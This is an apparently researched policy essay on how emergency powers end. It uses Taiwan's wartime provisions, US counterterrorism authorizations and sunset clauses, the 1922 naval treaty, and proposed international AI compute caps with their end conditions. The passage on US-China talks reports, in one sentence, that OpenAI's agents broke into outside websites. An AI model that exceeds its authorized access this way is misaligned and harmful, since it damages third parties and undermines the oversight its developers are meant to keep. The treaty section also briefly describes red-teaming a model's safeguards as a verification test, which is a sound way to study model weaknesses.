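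An American president would have less reason to end an emergency than Lee had. The Office of the President lists the end of the period of rebellion among Lee's democratic reforms, along with a fully re-elected legislature and direct presidential elections. The emergency had kept a political class in power, so everyone who wanted democracy had a reason to oppose it. Some 20,000 people marched through Taipei in April 1991. A crowd that size seems unlikely to march against limits on investment in Chinese chip companies. However, American voters can replace a president who refuses to end an emergency, whereas Taiwan's opposition could not win power until the emergency ended.

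Taiwan took 43 years to repeal its wartime provisions. By 1991, hardly anyone still believed in reconquering the mainland, and most of Chiang's generation had died or grown old. A government in the tenth year of an AI race, whose officials had built their careers on winning it, might find it much harder to admit that winning was no longer the aim.

The threat had eased by 1991, despite what Shaw said in 1987. Beijing had stopped shelling Kinmen in 1979 and reduced its forces on the opposite coast, according to Nieh. Taiwan's indirect trade with the mainland reached $4.4 billion in 1990, and one Hong Kong newspaper estimated that Taiwanese people had made more than two million visits there. China's armed forces were also far weaker than they are today. Lee could therefore treat Beijing as a rival government at fairly low risk. The missile tests of 1996 are better evidence that the change could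 survive a more dangerous period, although they lasted only weeks and the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area.

As China has grown stronger, Taiwan has tightened its security laws again, mostly through ordinary legislation. The Anti-Infiltration Act, in force since January 2020, makes it a crime to lobby, campaign or make political donations on the instructions of a hostile foreign power or with its funding. In March 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed bringing back military judges for serving soldiers accused of crimes such as spying. Legislators had moved soldiers' peacetime trials to civilian courts in 2013. Lai's proposal would not revive the military trials of civilians that made martial law notorious. A legislature can amend or repeal laws like these without first deciding whether the rivalry with Beijing is over. But like the Provisions, they have no end date, and legislators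 may find them as hard to repeal while Taiwan is under threat as Chiang's Assembly found the Provisions.

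## American counterterrorism powers in a conflict with no armistice

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States went to war with al-Qaeda, which had no capital to capture and no government that could surrender. Al-Qaeda kept changing as local groups joined it and others broke away. The powers that American presidents used against it are the closest precedent for AI-race measures, because the reason for them could weaken without any event to mark the change. One senior official tried to describe in advance what the end of the war would look like, which no president has done for the AI race.

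### Two powers without an end date

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on September 14, 2001, and President George W. Bush signed it four days later. The operative text is about sixty words long, and one member of Congress voted against it, as El Espectador's *El legado del 11-S* (2026) recounts. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines planned, carried out or aided the September 11 attacks, or harboured the people who did. It names no country or group and has no expiry date. Its stated purpose is to prevent further attacks by the same enemies, which a president can pursue for as long as any of them survive.

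When Congress passed the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), many members thought they were authorising force only against people with a real connection to the September 11 attacks (Goldsmith 2026, *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*). Presidents have since cited the law dozens of times for operations in the Middle East, Africa, South Asia and elsewhere (Bomboy 2026, *Looking Back*). Congress has never changed the wording, and Vladeck (2024), in *Justice Breyer and the AUMF*, treats that inaction as consent to a large shift of war powers to the president.

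Bush declared a national emergency on the day Congress voted. It gave him more authority to mobilise troops and the National Guard, and a companion emergency nine days later let the Treasury freeze the assets of suspected terrorists. The president must issue a notice each year to continue the first emergency, and the stated reason has barely changed. Bush's 2005 notice extended it "because the terrorist threat continues" (American Presidency Project). Obama used the same words in 2014 (Justia), and Biden (2021) used them in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks*, ten days after the last American troops left Afghanistan. Later that month Biden told the United Nations that, for the first time in twenty years, the United States was not at war.

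Both powers are still in force. Truthout reported that Trump renewed the emergency in September 2026, again on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues". At the end of that month, in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, Dixon (2026) was still asking Congress to repeal the authorization.

The authorization concerns the people behind a particular attack, whom the United States could, at least in principle, defeat. The emergency has no comparable endpoint because it concerns terrorism in general, which existed before al-Qaeda and will outlive it.

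### Johnson's tipping point

Jeh Johnson, then the Defense Department's chief lawyer, addressed this problem in a speech at the Oxford Union on November 30, 2012, *The conflict against al Qaeda and its affiliates* (Johnson, 2012). He described how earlier American wars had ended. British and American diplomats signed a treaty at Ghent in 1814, for example, and an American general agreed a ceasefire with Iraqi commanders in 1991. Johnson did not expect al-Qaeda to sign anything or lay down its arms, and he thought it impossible to kill or capture every terrorist who claimed a link with it.

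He instead proposed a "tipping point", when the United States would have killed or captured so many of al-Qaeda's leaders and fighters that the group could no longer attempt or launch a "strategic attack" on the country. The organisation that Congress had authorised the president to pursue in 2001 would then be "effectively destroyed", and the government, he argued, should stop treating the effort as an armed conflict. Police and intelligence agencies would take the lead against whoever was left, with the military in reserve for imminent threats.

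This end condition is carefully built. It can be met without the enemy's cooperation and while some danger remains. It also concerns only the organisation Congress had in mind, so the war could end even if there were still terrorists who had merely read al-Qaeda's propaganda. Johnson had already said that such people were a matter for the police.

But Johnson did not define a strategic attack or say how many leaders were enough, and he declined to predict a date. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, praised the speech as a serious attempt at a hard problem. The writer thought the end point lacked good criteria and would be difficult to recognize. Wells Bennett, a national security lawyer then at the Brookings Institution, saw a political difficulty in that policymakers would have to think about a threat that was no longer a war but was "still very serious" (quoted in FDD, 2012).

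Obama went further in a May 2013 speech at the National Defense University in Washington. "This war, like all wars, must end," he said. He promised to work with Congress to refine and ultimately repeal the 2001 authorization, and said he would not sign a law that expanded it. He wanted to replace a boundless war on terror with targeted efforts against particular networks but, unlike Johnson, he offered no test for deciding when to stop.

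### Why nobody declared the point reached

The enemy changed before anyone could apply Johnson's test. In 2014 the Islamic State captured much of Iraq and Syria, and Obama ordered air strikes against it. He had said he would not sign an expansion of the 2001 authorization, but he reinterpreted it to cover the Islamic State. Al-Qaeda had publicly disowned the group that February, but Obama's lawyers relied on the fact that it had grown out of al-Qaeda's former branch in Iraq.

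In early 2015 President Obama asked Congress for a separate authorization against the Islamic State that would have expired after three years, but Congress never passed it. By then Jeh Johnson was secretary of homeland security. The Manila Times (2015) contrasted his earlier vision of an end to the conflict with his new task of rallying a weary public for its next phase.

The tipping point has arguably come for the original group. In *Obama's AUMF Legacy*, Bradley and Goldsmith (2017) wrote that the United States had killed or captured al-Qaeda's senior leaders of 2001 or driven them underground. They also counted affiliates in Iraq, Yemen, Syria and Somalia, and considered al-Qaeda itself still a threat. In 2022 an American drone in Kabul killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's successor as al-Qaeda's leader. But Johnson's definition of the enemy included any organised armed group that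 had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States. The government could therefore count new affiliates as part of the same enemy, so destroying the original organisation was not enough to end the conflict.

No law required anyone to decide whether the point Johnson described in his speech had come. Neither Congress nor the president required an official to report on it each year, and an official who volunteered that it had come would have risked being blamed for the next attack.

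A finding that active hostilities had ended would also have forced the government to decide what to do with prisoners it had never tried. Johnson acknowledged that the military's authority to detain enemy fighters generally ends when active hostilities do. Guantánamo Bay has held 780 men. Fifteen remained there in September 2026, according to El Espectador, and the United States had cleared three of them for transfer years earlier.

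Goldsmith thinks the authorization has lost much of its importance. The United States now detains very few terrorism suspects, and some of the threats have weakened. Presidents have also developed broad theories of their power to use force under the Constitution alone, and Congress has quietly approved and managed the long conflict by other means. Dixon gives the law more weight, arguing that successive administrations have stretched it to fight a worldwide war with no end in sight. Both could be right, because a law that presidents seldom need can still be useful to a later president.

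A tipping point for the AI race would have much the same problem. The government might promise to end its restrictions once China's leading laboratories fall too far behind to catch up, but a new company or training method could then revive the threat, as the Islamic State revived the threat of terrorism.

### What ended the surveillance powers

Some counterterrorism powers did end, and most of them came from the USA PATRIOT Act. President George W. Bush signed the act on October 26, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It widened the government's surveillance powers, and Congress set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

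In March 2006 Congress made permanent fourteen of the sixteen Patriot Act provisions that had been due to expire. These included powers to share wiretap information between criminal investigators and intelligence agencies, and to search stored voicemail with a warrant. The expiry date had given opponents a chance to contest the renewal. In December 2005 a group of senators blocked it, on the day the New York Times revealed that President Bush had let the National Security Agency eavesdrop on Americans' international calls without warrants. Congress passed two short extensions and added some safeguards before making most of the powers permanent.

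Congress gave the other two provisions a new expiry date. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records and "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, with the approval of a secret court. The same deadlines applied to a 2004 provision that allowed surveillance of foreign "lone wolf" suspects who had no known tie to a terrorist group. As late as 2015, the government said it had never used this power.

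From 2006 the National Security Agency used section 215 to collect records of most telephone calls in the United States, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The secret court had approved this reading of the law. When the sunset clause brought the provision up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, Congress extended it without a public debate about its most important use, because the public and many legislators did not know the programme existed.

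Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, gave journalists documents about the programme, and the Guardian published the first in June 2013. An independent federal oversight board later reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised collection on this scale. The provision was due to expire on June 1.

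The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to extend the expiring surveillance powers unchanged, but he couldn't find the votes before the deadline, and they briefly lapsed. On June 2 Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them but ended bulk collection of telephone records that November. None of these pressures seems to have been enough alone. Snowden's leak exposed the programme and the court undermined its legal basis, but the agency kept collecting for two years after the leak. The deadline then meant that McConnell could not preserve the powers by doing nothing.

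The National Security Agency gave up the replacement, under which phone companies kept the records and the agency requested those connected with a suspect. It received some records it had no right to collect, deleted several years' worth of records in 2018, and stopped using the system by early 2019. The Trump administration still wanted Congress to renew the power that year, so an agency can evidently abandon a power that causes trouble and produces little even while officials want to keep it.

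The remaining provisions lapsed on March 15, 2020, although most members of both chambers supported some form of renewal. The House had passed a bill by 278 votes to 136 four days earlier, and in May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16. But Trump was furious about the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, and the Justice Department's inspector general had found serious errors in the FBI's applications to the secret court. Trump urged Republicans to vote no and threatened a veto, while some Democrats wanted stronger privacy protections, and House leaders withdrew the bill.

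The FBI had watched Page under a different part of the surveillance law that was not expiring. The expiring powers lapsed because of a dispute over something else, much as Vietnam had prompted senators to examine the Korean War emergency. Investigators could still use them in cases that began before the deadline.

Congress did not find in any of these decisions that terrorism had stopped being a threat. Obama renewed the September 11 emergency three months after he signed the USA FREEDOM Act, and Trump renewed it six months after the last provisions lapsed. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about AI-race measures, because it shows that a legislature can drop a power while the contest continues, but the timing depended heavily on a leak and a president's grievance.

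### The Iraq authorizations

The two authorizations for war against Iraq had much clearer end points. Congress passed one in 1991 to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, which American troops had done by March of that year. It passed the other in 2002 against the threat from Saddam Hussein's government, which American troops had overthrown by April 2003. Congress repealed both laws only in the annual defence bill that Trump signed on December 18, 2025, which also contained the COINS Act.

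The delay allowed Obama to cite the 2002 law as extra support for fighting the Islamic State, and the Trump administration to cite it for the January 2020 American drone strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Baghdad. The House voted to repeal the law in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, but each time the other chamber failed to act. Supporters of repeal argued that the Iraqi government was now an American partner and that the enemy named in the law no longer existed.

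An even older authorization, passed in 1957, lets the president use force to defend Middle Eastern countries against communist aggression. No president has ever invoked it, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but the authorization was still in effect in August 2026, when senators introduced another bill to repeal it, according to KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization*. KSL explains that an authorization does not expire when the conflict behind it ends.

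A recognisable ending therefore seems to make repeal easier, but still slow. Congress repealed the authorizations against Saddam's government, which had fallen, and left in place the one against a changing set of terrorist groups. The repeal came 22 years after Saddam's fall, as part of a bill that Congress enacts every year.

### Using a date instead of an event

Because wars can take too long to end in law and other contests may never end, a legislature can set a date for emergency powers to expire. Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed the most ambitious version of this idea in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). He thought a government needs extraordinary powers after a major attack, partly to reassure the public, but that calling the problem a war would let those powers last indefinitely.

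"The Emergency Constitution", a paper by Bruce Ackerman, proposes that the president could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet, a week or two at most. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. The first two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the second 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". South Africa's constitution has a milder form, in which a majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency for up to three months and every later extension needs 60 percent.

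The plan suits a threat with no clear end because nobody has to prove that the danger is over. The burden of proof grows as the threshold rises, and legislators who think the government has had long enough to write ordinary laws can vote no. Votes on the Patriot Act, given as percentages of votes cast, suggest how demanding the plan would be.

| Vote | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Original act, October 2001 | 357–66 (84%) | 98–1 (99%) |
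| Renewal, December 2005 and March 2006 | 251–174 (59%) | 89–10 (90%) |
| Four-year extension, May 2011 | 250–153 (62%) | 72–23 (76%) |
| USA FREEDOM Act, May and June 2015 | 338–88 (79%) | 67–32 (68%) |

The original act would have met an 80 percent threshold in both chambers, but none of these renewals would have. The comparison is imperfect, because members might have compromised more if they had needed 80 percent. Some opponents of the 2015 bill also thought it restricted surveillance too much, while others thought it did too little.

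One objection to Ackerman's plan is that just over a fifth of either chamber could end the powers during a campaign of attacks. He could answer that ordinary criminal and intelligence law would remain, and that a danger lasting for years needs permanent rules. But a simple majority can usually pass permanent rules, as Congress did when it made fourteen provisions permanent in 2006, and this leaves a large gap in the plan. A later majority could also repeal the escalator itself if Congress adopted it as a statute. The escalator would limit emergency powers more reliably if it were in the Constitution, but Americans very rarely amend the Constitution.

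### The 30-day bills

Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, first introduced a more modest proposal, the ARTICLE ONE Act, in 2019. A new emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and an approved emergency would need another vote every year. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recommends the same rules. It also recommends that the president estimate how long each emergency will last, and that the yearly vote apply to existing emergencies.

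At present, a president can continue an emergency unless two-thirds of both chambers override his veto. Under these bills, an emergency would end after 30 days unless a majority in each chamber voted to continue it, so either chamber could end it by not voting.

Members of both chambers introduced versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, but neither became law. A similar bill, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), followed in June 2025, and the House sent it to four committees. It would give a president 20 days on which each chamber is in session to win Congress's approval for an emergency, a period that can easily last more than a month. A president who failed to win approval could not declare substantially the same emergency again during that term. The bill would also limit debate so that opponents could not prevent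 a vote. No such reform had taken effect by September 2026, when Trump renewed the September 11 emergency with only a notice.

The ARTICLE ONE Act might not cover the measures discussed here even if it passed. Lee's 2019 version exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, because presidents use that law for routine sanctions. The 2023 emergency over rival countries' technology relies on IEEPA, so if the Act kept that exemption, a president could keep renewing the emergency without Congress.

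### How often sunset clauses take effect

Critics of sunset clauses say that renewal becomes a habit. The Defense Production Act and most of the national emergencies that presidents renew each year support this view. In Britain, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and set it to expire in six months. Parliament then renewed or replaced the act for a quarter of a century. It passed the permanent Terrorism Act in 2000, two years after the Good Friday Agreement largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. In "Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation" (2010), the political scientist John Finn doubts that expiry dates in terrorism laws usually produce the careful review that legislators promise.

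Expiry dates sometimes work. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, and the law that created independent prosecutors lapsed in 1999, after investigations under it had hurt both parties. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament granted them. Texas has abolished several dozen agencies since 1977 under a law that requires each one to justify its existence periodically, though many of those abolished were small.

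These cases suggest that powers tend to lapse when an organised group wants them gone or when the legislature cannot agree on the terms of renewal, and that legislators usually renew a measure when few people notice it or when voting against it looks dangerous. An AI-race measure that burdens a large industry is probably more likely to end on schedule than one that burdens scattered citizens. The cases do not give a reliable estimate of how often such powers lapse, since nobody chose them at random and laws with sunset clauses differ from laws without them.

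The yearly expiry of national emergencies has an even weaker record, because the president decides whether to renew them. A 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because Obama had renewed it early, in January 2017, and Trump did not issue the next notice until March 2018. The Brennan Center's list still treats it as continuing. An emergency over Russian uranium from nuclear weapons expired in 2013, but Obama had declared a new one in 2012 that protected the same property.

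### When a president ignores the deadline

A deadline also depends on the president obeying it. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, requires a president to end unauthorised military operations after 60 days. Reason's *The Senate's Failure To Rein in Trump on Iran* (2026) explains that Congress designed the rule to apply even without a vote.

American forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the war passed the time limit for hostilities without congressional approval on May 1. Trump sent Congress a letter declaring the hostilities "terminated" while a naval blockade continued, according to Common Dreams' *If Congress Can No Longer Stop an Unauthorized War* (2026). In June both chambers passed a resolution telling him to withdraw, but that kind of resolution never goes to the president for signature, and courts would probably treat it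 as having no legal force. A binding version failed in the Senate the next day. Fighting continued in September, according to *Trump is waging an illegal, costly war in Iran* (2026), a critical column in the Los Angeles Times.

In testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Goldsmith said that the executive branch read the 60-day limit as recognition that a president may use force without approval for that long. A future president could read a 30-day emergency rule the same way, and could do a great deal in 30 days.

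Defenders of the 30-day bills can still argue that their deadline would be easier to enforce than the War Powers Resolution. Judges usually refuse to decide whether a war is lawful, but most emergency economic measures affect particular companies and people, who can challenge a fine or a blocked deal in court. A judge could then rule on whether Congress had approved the emergency before the deadline, even if unwilling to rule on whether China still posed a threat.

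## A treaty as the endpoint: naval limits in 1922 and proposed limits on AI

A sunset clause lets one country drop its own measures while a rivalry continues. Rivals can also try to end the race by agreeing on a level at which everyone stops. Opponents of race measures could then cite the date the agreement took effect, much as they could cite the date of an armistice. Five naval powers made such an agreement in 1922.

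### Battleships in the ratio 5:5:3

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battleships. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and Japan wanted eight of each. Each government justified its programme largely by pointing to what the others were building. The ships were very expensive, and in May 1921 the Senate voted 74 to 0 to ask the president for a conference with Britain and Japan.

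Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap 30 American ships, 15 of them unfinished. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The whole list came to almost 1.9 million tons. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty on February 6, 1922.

| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
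|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The treaty also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and barred the signatories from starting any for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60 percent, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

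The US Navy stopped work on its unfinished battleships two days after the signing, about eighteen months before the treaty legally took effect. The government had justified its building programme by pointing to its rivals' programmes, and it stopped once the treaty publicly removed that justification. Few emergency measures have ended so quickly, and it helped that battleships are easy to count. Huntington expected an arms race to settle at a ratio when the weapons could be easily counted.

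### Cruisers, and Japan's notice

The 1922 treaty let navies build any number of cruisers, as long as each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. Most existing cruisers were smaller, so the limit became a target, and the competition moved to cruisers. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser limits. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the halt on building battleships to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new totals.

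The 1922 treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments told each other the size of their new ships, but Japan did not disclose that its Myōkō-class cruisers exceeded the limit by about a tenth. Cheating on that scale mattered little, since nobody could build an extra battleship unnoticed. Technical change mattered more. The treaty's ratio settled the competition in battleships, but the treaty also let navies turn some of their unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and within twenty years carriers had replaced battleships as the most important warships.

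The treaty was to run until at least December 31, 1936, and any party could end it by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan demanded equality. When the others refused, Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, and the treaty lapsed for everyone two years later. Japanese designers had already begun work on the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. In the autumn of 1937, Japan and the United States each started building a new battleship, eight days apart.

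It is fair to call the treaty a success, because it held back the most expensive part of the race for almost fifteen years. But it ended because one party no longer accepted its terms, and the case for building battleships returned in full. A treaty can suspend the justification for measures based on a race, but only for as long as the parties want it to.

### A cap on training compute

Several researchers have proposed similar limits for AI. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. That is about a twentieth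 of the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, and a tenth of the level at which the Treasury's general ban on AI investment in China begins. Developers could train systems using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 operations. People could keep using today's AI systems.

A cap on computation would not stop progress by itself, just as the 1922 limits on battleships did not stop countries from competing in cruisers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems that developers could still train. Scher and his colleagues therefore also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Such research might include methods for training a large model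 on many small groups of chips in different places.

Verification would start with the chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large numbers of them need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments would find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025) in a facility open to monitoring. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one above the cap. Banned research is much harder to detect, since a few people can do it with ordinary equipment, so the coalition would also rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

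Some researchers would add a means of enforcement. Finke describes proposals in which each signatory holds a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. He assumes no such system will exist, in which case a country would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

Scher and his colleagues believe their proposed agreement could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they concede that governments lack the political will and that new training methods could undermine the agreement.

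### How the limits would end

Finke quotes several conditions that Scher and his colleagues set for lifting the restrictions. There would have to be "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligence work, along with strong safeguards against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Governments would also have to create a global AI project that "proceeds with due caution". Unlike "dominance", these are real end conditions, but people could argue for years about whether a consensus existed and how much caution was due.

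In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, looked for better models in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once its aim is met. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early. The United States, for example, has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, though nobody claims its aim has been achieved.

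He then graded the possible conditions for relaxing a cap on computation. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition indicates whether the danger has passed.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
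| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

No condition for lifting the limits scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Finke considers accuracy more important, but the most accurate condition, progress in preparedness, is hard to turn into a test. In his example, a developer paid people to break its model's safeguards. After 3,000 hours, no tester had obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its trigger would have lifted the limits too soon.

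An incident-free record would be easier to check, but Finke doubts that safety under the restrictions shows that development would be safe without them. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an incident on purpose.

Under Finke's proposal, the restrictions would start at once and last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke borrowed the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. But Finke would postpone the terms for lifting the limits rather than the limits themselves.

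This is close to what Rossiter wanted, since the agreement has an end date from the start and the organisation that proposes the conditions cannot impose them. But the restraint ends on that date along with the emergency powers. A government that wants to race again could reject every proposed condition until the five years ran out. Finke also acknowledges that developers who expected the limits to expire would spend the time preparing, as Japan's naval designers did.

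### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each country's own interest. This challenges critics of AI treaties, who usually object that no country would keep to one because whichever country cheated would win. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

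In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause. Pausing is perfectly safe but slow, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. Four quantities determine the best choice:

- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when losing costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the value of winning safely;
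- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and how.

A simplified calculation shows how these interact. Suppose the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything, and a state that races against a paused rival is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, it gets an 85 percent chance of a prize worth 1 and a 15 percent chance of paying the catastrophe's cost, *C*. Racing pays only if

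0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5,

which means that *C* must be less than about 2.3. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good should therefore keep to the pause, provided its rival does. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the prize, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 1.3. In the full model, too, a smaller prize for winning makes a pause more stable.

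The condition about the rival matters because, in this simplified version, a state that pauses while its rival races faces the same risk of catastrophe as if it had raced, and gives up its chance of winning. So a mutual pause and a mutual race can both be stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". Their full model includes three other situations. In "Safe Harmony", the feared harm is so great that both states pause. In "Preemption", both race because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

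The results depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the typical estimate for human extinction is nearer 5 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the simplified threshold rises from 2.3 to 9. The model also leaves out other countries. Roussel and colleagues ask only whether states would want a moratorium, though they acknowledge that poor verification could make one impractical.

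They accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but think it is growing because officials, experts and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. That is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to sign a treaty, but less reassuring about how the treaty would end, because the model depends on the harm that governments perceive. A pause that was stable one year could become unstable the next if a new government worried less about AI or if the laggard caught up, even though neither change would show that development had become safe.

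### What a treaty would do to race measures

A treaty would do the most to undermine acceleration measures. If neither American nor Chinese laboratories could train larger systems, it would be hard to argue that an American state's safety law would give China the lead. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws would lose its main justification, though it would not lapse automatically. Officials might then apply the same reasoning to whatever the treaty left out. A cap on training could set off a race in robots, chip-making, or the computing power that companies use to run existing models.

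Measures that deny technology to rivals would probably survive an AI treaty. The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty promised not to sell or give their warships to any foreign navy, and an AI coalition would need a similar rule to keep chips from countries that had not joined. The United States might also keep its chip controls on China in case the agreement collapsed. A training cap would not remove the grounds for the 2023 investment emergency, which covers semiconductors and quantum technology as well as AI. In the yearly notices, presidents have justified that emergency by citing China's long-term strategies, and China could obey the cap without giving up those strategies.

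A treaty would also require controls that barely exist today. American companies would have to register their chips and admit inspectors, and American scientists would face legal penalties for some kinds of research. These controls would last as long as the treaty, so it would be unclear when to end them if nobody could tell when the treaty had achieved its aim.

The inspections would affect few people at first, since hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. But as algorithms improve, a smaller cluster can train an equally capable system, so the coalition would have to keep lowering its threshold. The research ban would be intrusive from the beginning. A treaty does, however, have a clearer end than a race, because anyone can see whether it is still in force. A legislature could write the inspection law to expire automatically if the treaty did.

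Finke would let a country leave the treaty with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. He chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A government could use that time to build one only if it had already arranged the electricity, the permits and the legal power to direct industry. This would give it a defensible reason to keep emergency powers in reserve throughout the treaty, and its rivals, seeing this, would have the same reason. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

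### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are not negotiating limits of this kind. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a formal dialogue on AI. A new series of talks, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, began in September 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising another exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing as promising one "in November 2026".

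The incident channel could help Washington convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had broken into outside websites. But one investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. The announcements did not specify either.

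In a speech on November 10, Bessent described modest aims for the next stage, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump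 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

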